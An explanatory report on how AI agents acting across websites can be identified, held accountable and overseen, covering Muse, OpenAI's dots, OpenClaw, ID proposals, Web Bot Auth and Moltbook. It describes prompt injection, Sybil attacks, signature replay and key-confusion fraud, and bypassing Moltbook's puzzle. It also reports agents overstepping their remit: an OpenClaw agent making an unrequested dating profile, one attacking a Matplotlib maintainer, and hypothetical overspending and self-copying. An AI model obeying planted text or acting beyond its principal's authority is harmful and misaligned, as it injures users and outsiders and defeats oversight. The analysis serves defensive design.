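# Identification, accountability and oversight of AI agents that act across online platforms

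## What cross-platform agents are and who stands behind them

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. A chatbot can recommend a bicycle wheel, while an agent can also search the shops, fill in the order form and pay. The model, usually a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text), interacts with the shop only through ordinary software. This software sends the model the goal and the contents of the current web page. The model returns a next step, such as clicking a certain button, and the software performs the step and sends back the result. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or something stops the process.

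A cross-platform agent acts on websites and services that its operator does not own. When a bank uses an agent to sort its own invoices, the bank issues the agent's account, sets its permissions, keeps the logs and can switch it off. When an agent shops, posts or writes code elsewhere, by contrast, those powers are split between different parties. The platform, meaning the website or service that receives the agent's requests, sets its own rules for access and keeps its own logs, which the agent's operator cannot read. The people who run the platform do not know the agent's instructions, and may not know that they are dealing with an agent.

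Most platforms were built for human visitors. The Indian newspaper Business Standard concludes that the internet still has no common way to determine what an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and who is responsible when something goes wrong. For example, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse from its marketplace as unauthorised within weeks of the agent's launch.

### Three products and their users

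Meta released Muse to the American public in September 2026, free for most uses. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Meta (2026). On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts and that about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, use Muse on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). He also said that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The count is already out of date because Muse reached Britain in November.

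OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to its cheaper Plus plan in December. Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud and can use more than 10,000 plugins, add-ons that connect it to particular services. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives no number of users. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, but that is at best a rough upper limit on the number of dot users, and it is unknown how many subscribers have ever given a dot a task.

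OpenClaw, by contrast, is a free program that people install on their own computer or on a rented server. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and a non-profit foundation now looks after it. Users send it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. By March 2026 it had 247,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Stars are a poor measure of use, though, and there is no reliable count of running copies. TechSpot found that by the time of a large update in August, OpenClaw had become a tool for a smaller, more committed group, who gave it narrow chores like watching an inbox.

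Control over an agent depends more on where it runs than on how many people use it. Meta hosts every Muse and OpenAI hosts every dot, so each company can in principle cut off any of its own agents. Nobody can cut off every copy of OpenClaw, because users host it themselves and can run it with models from many companies or with a model on their own machine. InfoQ (2026) notes that this self-hosted design leaves more of the responsibility with the user.

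### The chain of parties

A chain of people and companies stands behind any agent. The model developer trains the model. The agent builder writes the software that surrounds the model and connects it to tools. "Developer" alone covers both. The operator is the company that hosts a particular agent for customers or the person who runs it at home. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The platform receives what the agent sends.

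An agent can also affect outsiders who never chose to deal with it. In February 2026, the news agency AFP looked at prominent profiles on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where AI agents create profiles for people, and found at least one that used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent. She was not the principal, the operator or a customer of the platform.

One company often fills several of these roles. Meta trained Muse's model, built the agent and operates it. With OpenClaw, the roles are split among different parties. Whoever installs it is both operator and principal, the foundation and its volunteers are the builders, and the model may come from Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. So "the company behind the agent" can mean one firm for Muse, but three or four parties for OpenClaw, none of whom knows much about the others.

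### Ana's purchase

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. Ana tells her agent to buy a bicycle wheel for at most €120. Company B built and operates the agent, which uses a model from company C. B's agent pays through a payment agent that company D runs. Shop E sells the wheel.

To make the purchase, B's software might first send Ana's instruction to C's model, which returns a search as the first step. B's agent opens several shops' pages, and B passes the text of each page to the model, which selects a wheel at €112 from shop E. B's agent then asks D's agent for a way to pay. D, which holds Ana's card details, creates a single-use card number limited to that amount. B's agent enters the number and Ana's address in E's order form, and E posts the wheel.

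Ana has made a delegation here, a grant of limited authority, and B's agent has passed part of it on to D's. Each party sees only its own stretch of the transaction:

| Party | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the principal | Her instruction, any request for approval, the record B shows her, her card statement | The text that passes between B and C's model; D's checks |
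| B, builder and operator | The instruction, the pages the agent opened, every step it took | Why C's model chose one step over another; Ana's real card number; E's records |
| C, model developer | The text B sends and the text the model returns | Who Ana is, unless the text includes her name; whether the wheel arrived |
| D, operator of the payment agent | Ana's card, the amount, the name of the shop | What Ana asked for, unless B forwards it |
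| E, the platform | An order, a delivery address, a card number that works | The €120 limit; the roles of B and C; that software placed the order, unless the agent identifies itself |

An outsider would see less still. If the agent gave a neighbour's address by mistake, the neighbour would see a parcel.

Some of this information is hidden deliberately, which protects Ana because a hijacked agent cannot leak a card number it was never given. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card so that the real details stay hidden. OpenAI's wallet also keeps the card details from both the dot and the shop. Meta states that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it.

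When something goes wrong under this arrangement, each party knows only part of what happened. Suppose the wheel costs €180, which is over the limit, and the agent buys it anyway. E received a valid order and had no way of knowing about the limit. D received a request for €180 and had no reason to refuse it unless B had also sent the limit. C's servers processed the text in which the mistake occurred, along with a great many other texts, and nothing marked it as a mistake. B has the most information, but it can't tell from its own log why the model ignored the limit, and it may have the most to lose from a full account. Ana knows what she asked for and what she paid, but little about what happened in between.

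Small changes in the set-up affect what each party can see. If B runs a downloaded copy of C's model on its own servers, C sees nothing. If E has a connector, a dedicated link between the shop's software and the agent, E knows which company's agent is calling. Muse has connectors with some British retailers and uses the ordinary websites of others, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). Meta has also announced a version of Muse whose data and conversations only the user can decrypt. Even Meta, as the operator, could not read what that agent had been doing, though it could presumably still shut down the machine running it.

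### Three meanings of "decentralised"

People often call such agents decentralised, but the word covers at least three situations that have little in common. Broadly, an agent is decentralised if its operation or control does not rest with a single party that can see and stop all of it.

Ana's purchase already fits that definition, because several companies each control part of it. B can halt the agent, C can cut off B's access to the model, D can refuse to pay and E can cancel the order. All four have names and addresses, but they lack a shared record and an agreed way of acting together. Contracts or technical standards could in principle supply both.

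In a second situation, many agents interact without a coordinator. Suppose ten thousand people send agents to buy the same wheel on the same morning, and E uses its own agent to set prices. The price rises sharply, the buying agents turn to other shops, and prices there rise too. Every agent has a known operator and stays within its instructions. Nobody ordered the result, and a complete file on any one agent would not explain it. Roughly similar conditions already exist. Moltbook, a social network meant for agents such as OpenClaw, opened in January 2026 and brought together agents from many separate owners.

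"Decentralised" can also describe an agent for which no controlling operator can be found. The operator may be hiding, may have died, or may have forgotten the agent while it keeps running on a prepaid server. These cases look the same from outside. The agent that published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib in February 2026 at first seemed to be such an agent, because nobody could identify its operator. Nobody is available to sign a contract or receive a complaint, so anyone who wants to stop such an agent has to target what it depends on, such as its server, its accounts and its access to a model.

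Not all open-source agents belong under this last heading. If Ana runs a copy of OpenClaw on her laptop, she clearly controls it and can stop it. Open code does make it easier to run an agent anonymously, and when the model runs locally, there is no outside company running it that might notice a problem. But whether anyone can find the operator depends on how each copy is set up.

### Identification, accountability and oversight

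Identification, accountability and oversight are separate, as Ana's purchase shows, though discussions of agents tend to treat them as one. Identifying an agent does not by itself make anyone answer for it or keep it under control.

Identification means distinguishing one agent from others and, where needed, connecting it with the people behind it. It may rely on an identifier, a name or number that B attaches to its agent's requests. Suppose E receives one with the wheel order, checks it, and establishes beyond doubt that the agent belongs to B. The order turns out to be one of five hundred that B's agents placed by mistake. If B is a shell company with no money, in a country whose courts E cannot practically use, nobody will answer for the damage even though E knows whose agent placed the order.

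Accountability means being obliged to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Asking whether an agent is accountable therefore requires specifying who must answer to whom. For example, B might promise in its terms to refund any purchase above the customer's limit. Ana could then hold B to refunding the €60 overspend even if E never learned that an agent had placed the order. A company can also be accountable to a public authority. The Paypers reported that Meta agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, before Muse's British launch. The scheme is voluntary and therefore weaker than a duty, but a named company that has made a public promise to a regulator is still easier to hold to account than an unknown one.

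Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or halt what an agent does. Both big commercial products rely on the principal for it. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) promises that Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and OpenAI promises that the user reviews and approves every purchase by a dot. Muse also has a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel may well catch errors, but its check counts as human oversight only if it brings in a person. If Ana approves the €112 order on her phone but E sees only an anonymous browser session, there is oversight without identification. If she has told B's agent to stop asking, no person looks at the €180 order before the payment goes through, even if B is fully identified and must refund her.

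Something close to this has happened. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and let it connect to sites made for agents. He later found that it had created a MoltMatch profile for him and was screening possible partners, which he had not explicitly told it to do. Luo was both the operator and the principal, his identity was never in doubt, and he could have stopped the agent at any moment if he had known what it was doing.

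## What exactly an agent's identity refers to

The identity of Jack Luo's dating agent could refer to the AI model it ran on, its copy of OpenClaw, the process running that copy on a particular machine, or Luo, whom the agent described in the profile it created. An identifier could name any of these, and people who ask for "the agent's identity" often mean different ones.

Ana's bicycle wheel shows what depends on the choice. Shop E receives her order with an identifier attached, and what E learns varies with the thing that the identifier names:

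| The identifier names | What E learns | What E still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The model, such as one version of C's model | Which test results and known weaknesses apply | Who is using the model, and with what instructions |
| The agent product, B's shopping agent | Which company to contact | Which of B's many customers the order came from |
| One running copy, a process on B's server | Which process B should halt | Whom the process was serving |
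| One session, Ana's exchange about the wheel | Which instructions and earlier steps led to the order | Whether the same customer returns tomorrow in a new session |
| The responsible person or company | Whom to bill or sue | Which software acted, and whether it is still running |

To deal with a bad order, E would probably need to identify at least two of these: the running copy, to get it stopped, and the person or company, to get its money back.

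In *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated. They warn that confusing these leads to mismatched solutions. For example, a model card, in which a developer describes a model's training and test results, is the closest thing a model has to identity papers, but it doesn't prove that the model now answering is the one described.

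*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) instead distinguishes two kinds of identity by purpose. "Thin" identity ties each act to a human principal, much as banks must know their customers. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another, so that the one that misbehaved can be penalized. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need both, because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews. They propose the A-corp, a company that humans would own and AIs would run. Only acts carrying the company's digital certificate would count as its acts. The AIs running it would have a reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, since they could lose the company's money and computing power by sharing it carelessly. Arbel and colleagues therefore predict, from economic reasoning, that each A-corp would come to behave like one agent over time,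 but this has not been tested.

### The ID proposals of Chan and colleagues

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose attaching an ID to each "instance", which they define as one user together with one history of interaction. A chat session is roughly one instance. They chose this unit because the user's instructions, a malfunction or an attacker can make two sessions with the same model behave quite differently. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies the maintenance record of one particular Boeing 747.

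The ID would contain an identifier and a set of attributes. One part of the identifier would be common to every instance of the system, and the other would be unique to each instance. The attributes could include a description of the system and its test results, a database of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. The deployer, the company that runs the system for users (B in Ana's purchase), would issue the ID and send it with each request to a service. Different recipients would see different attributes. E might see the incident record, while only a public authority could see Ana's name. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without an ID use services.

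This scheme suits Muse and OpenAI's dots, because Meta and OpenAI run them and could issue the IDs. It is a poor fit for OpenClaw, because people run their own copies. For such agents, the 2024 paper suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, but it leaves the details to future work.

Seven months later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) split the scheme into three parts that different parties could supply. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links them to the agent or its acts, as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action. Certification covers claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it, and these could come from the user, the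 deployer or an outside auditor. The third part, the agent ID, can refer to both. Each part can exist without the others, so E could know that a real, traceable person is responsible for an order but know nothing about the agent, or have an excellent audit of an agent whose owner is anonymous.

### What engineers have built since

By April 2026, the most mature tools identified running processes. Otsuka and colleagues rated only one family of the standards and rules they examined as ready for production. It consists of SPIFFE, which gives each process a short-lived credential, and a related effort called WIMSE. The company Block already uses both. But E would learn little from such a credential unless it had reason to trust the issuer, and a shop usually has no relationship of trust with an outside agent's operator.

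For agents from different companies, Google's A2A protocol provides an Agent Card, a small file that lists an agent's name, skills and login requirements. The publisher writes the card, and no outsider vouches for the model or its behaviour. Most organisations do even less to identify their agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that give a program access to a service.

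Researchers have defined an agent's identity in different ways. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype that gives each "AI scientist" a permanent number and a public record of its base model, model version and human operator. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) computes the identifier from the agent's own cryptographic key, though so far only in a simulation where a single process both creates and checks the signatures.

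An agent also collects identifiers as it moves between sites. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses "partial identity" for what is known about an agent in one domain and defines the agent's total identity as the union of its partial identities. Ana's agent might have a customer number at B, a payment record at D and a browser session at E. Combining these requires already knowing that they belong to the same agent, which is often what an investigator is trying to find out.

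### Identifier, authentication and attestation

Anyone can type the identifier B-4471 into a request to E, so the identifier alone doesn't prove who sent it. Authentication is proof that the request comes from the holder of the identifier. Usually the agent's software signs the request with a private key, which it keeps secret, and E checks the signature with the matching public key. Attestation is a signed statement about the agent's make-up, such as its model version or the software it runs in. If E has authentication without attestation, it knows that the holder of B-4471's key sent the request, but not what kind of software the holder is.

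SPIRE, the reference program for SPIFFE, uses attestation to decide whether to issue a credential. It checks which user account the requesting process runs under, which software package it started from and which cloud machine it is on. It issues the credential only if these details match an existing registration. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't simply request another program's credential.

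Because B's software calls C's model over the internet, such an inspection of B's server could confirm the software but miss the model. C would have to attest to the model separately, and E would have to believe C. Otsuka and colleagues describe a research design that puts a hash of the model's parameters, a kind of digital fingerprint, into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Even with a correct fingerprint, E could not predict what the agent will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

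### From a valid signature to a trustworthy agent

It is tempting to argue that the signature is valid, so the agent is trustworthy. Written out for Ana's order, the argument needs five premises:

1. *The signature matches the public key on file for B's agent.* E can check this by computation, and the result is normally reliable.
2. *Only B's agent can use the private key.* This depends on B's security. It fails if someone steals the key, or if B gives the same key to several agents.
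3. *The agent fits the description in its ID.* A signature protects the description against alteration but does not make it accurate. As of April 2024, Chan and colleagues noted, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.
4. *Whoever wrote or certified the description was honest and competent.* TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites and often skipped the checks it advertised. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that the sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than the sites without one.
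5. *An agent that fits the description will handle this order properly.* It may not. Prompt injection, for example, is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions, and it can take effect just after a successful check. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of identity and not the "content" of the agent.

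So the signature establishes only the first of the five premises. E can still use it to refuse a known offender or send a complaint to the right company, neither of which requires the agent to be trustworthy.

### Four hard cases

Suppose B copies Ana's agent a thousand times, along with its instructions, memory and key. All the copies sign with the same key, so E sees their activity as coming from one agent. If B gives each copy a new key, E sees a thousand agents, even though only their keys differ. Otsuka and colleagues point out that copies of a file are cryptographically indistinguishable, and that enforcing uniqueness would require tying the identity to a piece of hardware. Under the 2024 scheme of Chan and colleagues, each copy would be a new instance linked to the original, because the copies can act differently after they are made.

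The number of agents depends on what E wants to do. To limit sales to one wheel per customer, E should count customers, and there is only one. To stop a single copy that has begun sending faulty orders, E has to identify that copy among the thousand. Someone trying to rig a vote would want all thousand copies counted separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a Sybil attack, in which a single agent poses as many to manipulate anything that uses the number of agents as a signal.

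In another case, B switches to a cheaper model after the agent has put the wheel in E's basket but before it pays. The proposals give different results:

- Under the 2024 scheme, the system part of the identifier should change with the model, so E would see one agent choose the wheel and another pay for it.
- Under the fingerprint design, the old identity would become invalid and the payment might fail.
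- The identifier in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* would stay the same, because it depends only on the key. Attestation is a separate check.
- An *AICID* number is permanent, so it would presumably stay the same too, but its public record would be wrong until somebody corrected the model version.

A stable identifier with an up-to-date model field seems to fit a sale best, because E mainly cares who is paying. Someone investigating why the agent ignored Ana's €120 limit would also need the exact time of the switch.

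Agents can also start other agents. B's agent might launch five sub-agents to search five shops, and one of them might overload E's site with requests. If E blocks that sub-agent's identifier, the parent can start another one with a clean record. Linking each sub-agent's ID to its parent's would help. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. This works only if every company involved issues IDs and passes the links on. A user could avoid the links by choosing a company that doesn't issue IDs, running agents at home, or copying text from one session into another by hand.

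The records also have to outlast the agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

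Prompt injection is harder still, because it leaves every unit in the table unchanged. A page at another shop might contain hidden text telling the agent to send three wheels to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the model, the product, the running copy, the session and Ana are all the same as before, and the order reaches E with a valid signature. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could scan the agent's history for planted text while the agent runs and add a certificate to its ID. That party would have to read the whole history, including Ana's private details, and the certificate could be out of date as soon as the agent opened another page. *AgentDID* (2026) likewise calls for checks on an agent's current state as well as its identifier. Without such checks, identification helps only afterwards, because E knows to call B.

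### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened on 28 January 2026, identified them almost entirely by a secret string, the API key. An owner sent an agent there by telling it to read an instruction file on the site, as the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog. The agent registered and received its key, which it included in later requests. A copy of the instructions, *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook*, contains the sentence "Your API key is your identity." The account remained pending until the owner claimed it with a post on X. This tied the account to an X handle but didn't prove who was behind the handle.

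A human also needed only the key to pose as an agent. Anyone who had it could publish a post with an ordinary web request, and nothing in the request showed whether a person or a model had written the text. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, the site's database was open to anyone on the internet and included the keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, so an outsider could have posted as any of them. Wiz alerted the site on 31 January, and its maintainer closed the gap within hours.

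In early February, Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle that was supposed to keep people out rather than software. The poster has to solve a maths problem, written in garbled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a human. The post stays hidden until then, although trusted agents can skip the puzzle, according to skills.cat's *moltbook bot*, another copy of the instructions. The puzzle tests whether the poster can parse the text quickly, which in practice mostly means having a language model at hand, but it can't show who decided what to post. A person can write the post and have a script pass the puzzle to a model, and the research firm 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, notes that people can also get past it manually. The firm also found a burst of 4,999 posts in one minute on 31 January, part of a campaign that was probably the work of a single operator,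 but this was before the puzzle existed and so isn't evidence of how well it works.

The exposed database also contained about 17,000 owner accounts, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz called these human owners, but one person can have several accounts under different X handles. The average is also doubtful because agents register before anyone claims them, so many may have had no owner account. In June 2026, the site's counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which only 206,839, about 7%, were "human-verified". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats the gap between agents and owners as some evidence of fabricated identities. That goes a little far, since a person who openly runs 88 agents has not fabricated any identities.

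In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate from the timing of posts how many of the accounts were agents acting on their own. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so the study measured how irregular the gaps between an account's posts were by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. An account that posts at regular intervals scores close to 0. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

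Timing is only an indirect sign of autonomy, however. A person's script on a timer would count as autonomous, and an agent with an unreliable internet connection might count as human-influenced. The main check on the method was a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which every agent needed a new key. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, and Li takes this as confirmation, arguing that scheduled agents had to wait for their owners to notice. But Li also attributes a rise in regular accounts over the following days to scheduled agents that needed no manual set-up and so returned before the humans did. These explanations can't both be right, so the percentages are rough estimates at best.

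Even the number of people operating a group of accounts can be unclear. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments (32%), almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes from patterns like this that one person controlled all four, but acknowledges that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against a single operator. Each account had its own name, but the names were not enough to determine whether one person or several controlled them.

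## How a website recognises an agent

On Moltbook, an agent registered first and received a key from the site. Most websites have no such arrangement with the agents that visit them. When Ana's agent opens shop E's pages for the first time, E has not issued it a key, so E can judge the agent only by its request.

### Browser names and network addresses

A web request begins with headers, short labelled lines that the visitor's software sends ahead of any content. One of them, the user-agent string, describes the software, for example as Chrome on Windows. A cooperative agent can put its own name there, but any program can send any text. Impostors often copy the user-agent string of Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google's search engine, because few sites want to block it. An honest agent may also send a misleading string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier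 and Major, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls the Chromium browser and presents itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

E can also compare the request's IP address, the number of the network connection it came from, with a list that the agent's operator publishes. An address is harder to fake than a string, because E sends its reply there. But the list describes machines, and cloud companies rent the same machines and addresses to one customer after another. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a list as out of date a week after it is written. B could buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block might come with a previous user's bad reputation. If Ana ran OpenClaw on her laptop instead, E would see the address of her home connection, as it does when she does the shopping herself.

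Reverse DNS looks up the domain name listed for an address. Whoever controls the address can enter any name, including Google's, so E must then check that the name leads back to the same address. An impostor fails this second check. The method suits a company like Google, which runs its own network, but for a small operator on rented servers, the lookup may return only the cloud company's name.

B could instead agree on a password with each shop. That works between a few partners, but B's agent may visit thousands of shops, most of them only once.

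### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a procedure for signing an agent's requests so that a site with no previous connection to the agent can check where they come from. Cloudflare, whose servers filter traffic to other people's websites, proposed it in May 2025. The procedure uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests from February 2024. The current specification is a draft by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google.

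If B used it for Ana's order, the steps would be these:

1. B creates a private key and the matching public key.
2. B puts the public key in a key directory, a small file on its own domain, say company-b.example. The file's location within the domain is the same for everyone, so E knows where to look.
3. When the agent is ready to order, B's software adds three headers to the request. Signature-Agent gives the address of B's domain. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the signature was made and when it expires, and which key made it. Signature holds the signature itself.
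4. E reads the Signature-Agent header, fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks out the right key. It can keep a copy for later requests.
5. E checks the signature against the request it received, and checks that the signature has not expired.

In simplified form, the order might contain the following:

| Part of the request | Content | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
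| Destination | shop-e.example | Always |
| Signature-Agent | company-b.example | Always |
| Time of signing and expiry | 10:00:00 and 10:01:00 | Always |
| Key ID, which software computes from the key itself | k7Qx2 | Always |
| Action and page | Submit a form to the checkout page | Only if B chooses |
| The order itself | One wheel, €112, Ana's address | Only if B adds a digest |

The last two rows are important for a purchase. A signature with only the compulsory parts is valid for any request to shop E until it expires. Anyone who obtained a copy, perhaps from a carelessly stored log, could attach it to an order for ten wheels to a different address. B can prevent this by including a digest, a short fingerprint of the order's content, and signing that too. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch a page and have no content to protect, but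 it seems well worth including for a shopping agent.

Even with a digest, a thief could resend the identical order. E can refuse to accept the same signature twice, but the draft does not require it to. A short signature lifetime limits the damage. The draft recommends at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare, which does not check for repeats, suggests about a minute, according to Rijo.

E must also record which domain each key came from. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key on his own domain and visits E, which stores the key. On his next visit he signs with the same key but names company-b.example in the Signature-Agent header. If E searched its store by key ID alone, it would find the key, accept the signature and attribute the request to B. B could not detect this, because nobody would have fetched its directory. The draft therefore requires E to look up the domain and the key together.

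If E can't complete the check, for instance because B's directory is offline, the draft treats the request as "unverified" rather than "invalid" and recommends that E fall back on its usual methods.

A stolen private key is a harder problem, because the draft provides no way to revoke a key immediately. B can delete the key from its directory, but sites that hold a copy will keep accepting it until the copy expires. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, copies expire after a day. B can at least change keys without having to establish its identity with E again, because E recognises the directory's address rather than the particular key.

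Many sites will never run these checks themselves. Cloudflare runs them for sites behind its network, and Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a similar service, in which Akamai verifies the signature and the site's owner decides whether to allow, delay or block the agent.

As of December 2026, Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026 to develop it into a standard. The current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Companies began using Web Bot Auth before it was finished. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in July 2025, and some agents still send an older form of the Signature-Agent header.

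### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, E knows that somebody who holds a key from company-b.example's directory signed those parts of the request, and that whoever controls the domain vouches for the key. E can recognise the same party next time, limit how many requests it makes, or block it.

A valid signature doesn't prove to E that company-b.example belongs to an honest company, or to the company E expects. A fraudster could register company-b-shopping.example, publish a key there and produce valid signatures.

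E doesn't learn about Ana either. The protocol identifies services, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual because sites could use it to track that person. If B signs for all its customers with one key, E can't tell their agents apart. Sometimes a site can't identify the operator either. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, so a shop that receives the signature can tell whose service the agent runs on but not which company is running it. Amazon plans separate keys for customers.

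In *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare post from July 2026, Lee and Becker note that a site's owner may trust the payments company Stripe without trusting everyone who has built a weekend project with Stripe's tools. They propose that each company in between add a line naming the operator whose traffic it is passing on. The owner would then have to trust those companies to fill in the line correctly.

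The site also can't use the signature to check Ana's €120 limit, because the draft leaves authorisation and delegation out of scope. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that works through another company's remote browser. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature covers the agent's. The site can tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

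Recognising an agent also doesn't guarantee that it will behave well, as the case of prompt injection showed. An operator that E has blocked can abandon its domain and set up another. The draft doesn't try to prevent this, since it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A block therefore hurts a company with an established name much more than a new one.

### How many agents identify themselves

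Several large companies now sign at least some of their agents' requests. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google started with some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. But according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, published in May 2026, Google calls its signing experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. So a request labelled as Google's may be genuine even if it is unsigned.

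Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection, publishes a *Detectable Bots Directory* that sorts automated visitors into "signed", "verified" and "unknown". The signed ones include the browser agent AGI Agent and the cloud browser Anchor. Amzn-User, which fetches pages for users of Amazon's services, is only "verified", presumably by older methods. The unknown ones include AdsPower's SunBrowser, an "anti-detect" browser for people who run many accounts. The directory classifies whole products, so one that signs one request in a hundred is listed the same way as one that signs them all.

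Rijo reports that machines make 57.4% of web requests, a figure apparently taken from Cloudflare's traffic data, but Meunier and Major write that most requests carry no signature. They add that a site cannot infer anything from a missing signature, because the visitor may be a person, an agent whose operator has never heard of the protocol, or an agent that is hiding.

### Cloudflare's settings for agents

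A website may block an agent even if the agent identifies itself correctly. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare replaced its single switch for blocking AI bots with separate controls for search engines, AI training and AI agents. It recommends that new sites block agents on pages that carry ads, and that new sites without ads allow them. Owners can change either setting. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its recommendations affect many sites.

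According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, Cloudflare also planned to block agents on pages with ads, rather than only recommend it, for older sites that had used the old switch to block AI bots.

Lee and Becker had explained why in July, writing that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wants a person to land on the page and see it. They define an agent as automation that acts for a person, usually in real time, which covers both a chatbot fetching a page and a model driving Chrome. They also changed what Cloudflare's "Verified" label does. Verified bots used to get in by default, but now the label only makes a bot eligible, and the owner's setting for its category decides whether it gets in. To earn the label, an operator must represent itself honestly and not abuse its access.

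For Ana, this could mean that her agent can read shop E's page, which has no ads, but not an independent review of the same wheel on a site funded by advertising. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* notes that the preset affects the tools people use to compare products, and that site owners can only block agents because they can't yet publish a request for them to stay away, as they can with AI training.

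Cloudflare can apply the setting only to agents it recognises. A signed agent is easy to recognise and therefore easy to block, while an unsigned one that runs in an ordinary browser with an ordinary user-agent string may go undetected. Signing helps on sites that welcome agents, but operators have a reason not to sign on sites that don't.

### Amazon and Muse

Amazon's dispute with Meta is partly about how a website recognises an agent. Meta launched its Muse agent on 8 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to stop the agent from accessing Amazon's shop, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September. People who tried to shop there with Muse saw pop-up messages stating that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

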